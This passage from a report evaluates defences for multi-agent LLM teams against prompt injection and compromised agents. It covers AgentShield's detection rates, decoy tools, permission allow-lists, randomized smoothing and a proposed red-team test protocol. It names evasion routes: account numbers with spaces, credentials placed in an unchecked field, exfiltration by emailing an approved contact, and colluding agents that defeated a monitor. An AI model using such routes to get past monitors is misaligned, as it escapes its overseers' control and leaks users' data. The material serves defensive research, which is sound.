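| Model | Alarms, all attacks | Alarms, successful attacks | Fake tools triggered | Approved lists triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 117 of 129 (90.7%) | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 125 of 125 (100%) | 59 | 127 |
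| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | Too few to estimate | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | Too few to estimate | 8 | 106 |

The raw detection rate is low because the models ignored most of the attacks, which left AgentShield nothing to detect. The rate among successful attacks is more useful to an operator, but the number of successful attacks is in doubt. In the table, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded on each of the first two models. In a separate comparison, Rassul and Rashid report that without a defence, 10% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini and none on GPT-5-mini. They may have defined success differently, and until that is clear, the 90.7% and 100% rates are hard to interpret.

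The approved lists also triggered far more often than the fake tools, and the fake credentials never triggered in these tests. The results therefore support permission rules more strongly than decoys.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini, the only model on which Rassul and Rashid tested this. With this sample size, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.79% at 95% confidence. In the example with 1,000 agents, that rate would produce about 8 false alarms, as many as the correct alarms.

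Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks for attackers with different levels of knowledge about the defence. AgentShield caught all 43 that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, and none succeeded on GPT-5-mini. On the two open models, AgentShield missed 7 of 41 successful attacks, either because account numbers contained spaces or because the agent put stolen credentials in a field that AgentShield didn't check. Not all of the 48 attacks were serious attempts at evasion. One published example instructs the agent to run `export_all_user_data`, which would set off the trap.

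Unlike a vote, decoys can work even when most agents in a team share a weakness. They may still point to the wrong source. If the researcher's message persuades the coder to call a fake tool, the alarm identifies the coder, not the researcher. In the invoice example, no agent would trigger a decoy because each uses only the ordinary tools for its job.

### Fixed permission rules

A rule that the coder may install only packages on an approved list would block the attacker's library, however the attack reached the team. The rule works without detecting the attack, and the false approval in the shared memory doesn't affect it as long as the agents can't edit the list.

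The rule-based check in Yang's study did badly on unfamiliar cloud services because it listed what to block. A list of permitted actions would instead block anything its author didn't foresee. The user asked the invoice team to choose a library, and a good choice might not be on the list. A person would then have to approve it, preferably without relying on the team's own notes.

Permission rules also miss attacks that use permitted actions. Rassul and Rashid give the example of an email to an approved contact. If the attacker can read that contact's mailbox, an agent could email the invoices to the contact without breaking a rule.

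Stricter designs control how information moves between components, but they make agents somewhat worse at ordinary work. Rassul and Rashid report that CaMeL, which tracks which data influenced each tool call, reduces task completion from 84% to 77%. In ORBIT, using a second model to summarise all tool output lowered the share of bugs fixed in normal runs by 9 percentage points, because the summaries left out useful details.

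### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs the same classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority result. It offers a mathematical guarantee against any attack that changes the input by no more than a stated amount.

Suppose the classifier examines a log of ten messages two at a time and calls each pair "normal" or "suspicious". There are 45 pairs, and each message appears in nine of them. If an attacker rewrites one message, at most nine verdicts change. If at least 32 pairs had the same verdict beforehand, at least 23 still do, so the majority verdict stays the same. (With longer logs, software would examine a random sample of the pairs, which adds some statistical uncertainty.)

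| Messages rewritten | Verdicts that could change | Pairs that must agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 45 | 32 of 45 |
| 2 | 17 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| 3 | 24 of 45 | No guarantee possible |

The operator has to assume a limit on how many messages the attacker can rewrite, but doesn't need to know what the attacker writes. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that exceeds this limit or acts through a tool without changing the log.

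For embeddings, smoothing adds random noise instead of selecting messages. With two possible verdicts and normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the majority verdict can't change as long as the embedding moves by less than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$ is the share of noisy copies that receive the majority verdict and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the distance is 0.64. It's hard to translate this into a limit on text, because a harmless rewording might move the embedding further than a change of library name.

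A stable verdict may also be wrong. If 32 pairs of messages look normal before the attack, the log is guaranteed to still count as normal after the attacker rewrites one message, even if that message now recommends the attacker's library. Smoothing is therefore better suited to protecting the team's decision. If the code chose a library from each pair, and at least 32 pairs led to the safe one, rewriting one message couldn't change the result. Smoothing can also prevent the attacker from silencing an alarm by rewriting one message, provided the detector recognises the attack by a wide enough margin.

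### A convincing test

A test of detection under unknown attacks should separate the people who build the detector from those who attack it. It could work as follows:

1. **Build.** The developers use normal runs and, if they wish, attacks with one route and one goal, such as web pages that cause wrong answers. They then fix the detector, including its cut-off.
2. **Attack.** A separate group tests new wordings of the known attack, a new route with the old goal, the old route with a new goal, and attacks where both are new. The new route could be a tool description and the new goal a data leak. Reporting each result separately would show which change causes the detector to fail.
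3. **Vary the number of attackers.** Some teams have one compromised agent, some have several that collude, some have a compromised majority, and many have none. The detector receives neither the number nor a description of the attack.
4. **Change the normal work.** Some teams without an attacker get a new tool, a new kind of task or documents in another language. The developers may not retrain the detector until the testers have measured its false-positive rate.
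5. **Let the attacker adapt.** The attackers learn how the detector works and can try several versions of each attack. The results give the success rate after one attempt, ten attempts and a hundred.
6. **Measure the cost.** The same teams do the same normal tasks with and without the defence. The testers report how many tasks each version completes, and the extra time and model calls.

The test needs many teams without attackers to establish a low false-positive rate. If 1% of agents are compromised and the detector catches 80% of them, half of its flags are correct when the false-positive rate is about 0.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, testers would need about 470 independent normal cases without a false alarm. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.09%, and showing that would take more than 4,000 such cases. Agents in the same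 team influence one another, so a team of five shouldn't count as five independent cases.

The testers should also compare the detector with simple alternatives, such as a list of approved packages or a majority vote on the first answers. In ORBIT's tests against colluding agents, the monitor did no better than having no defence.
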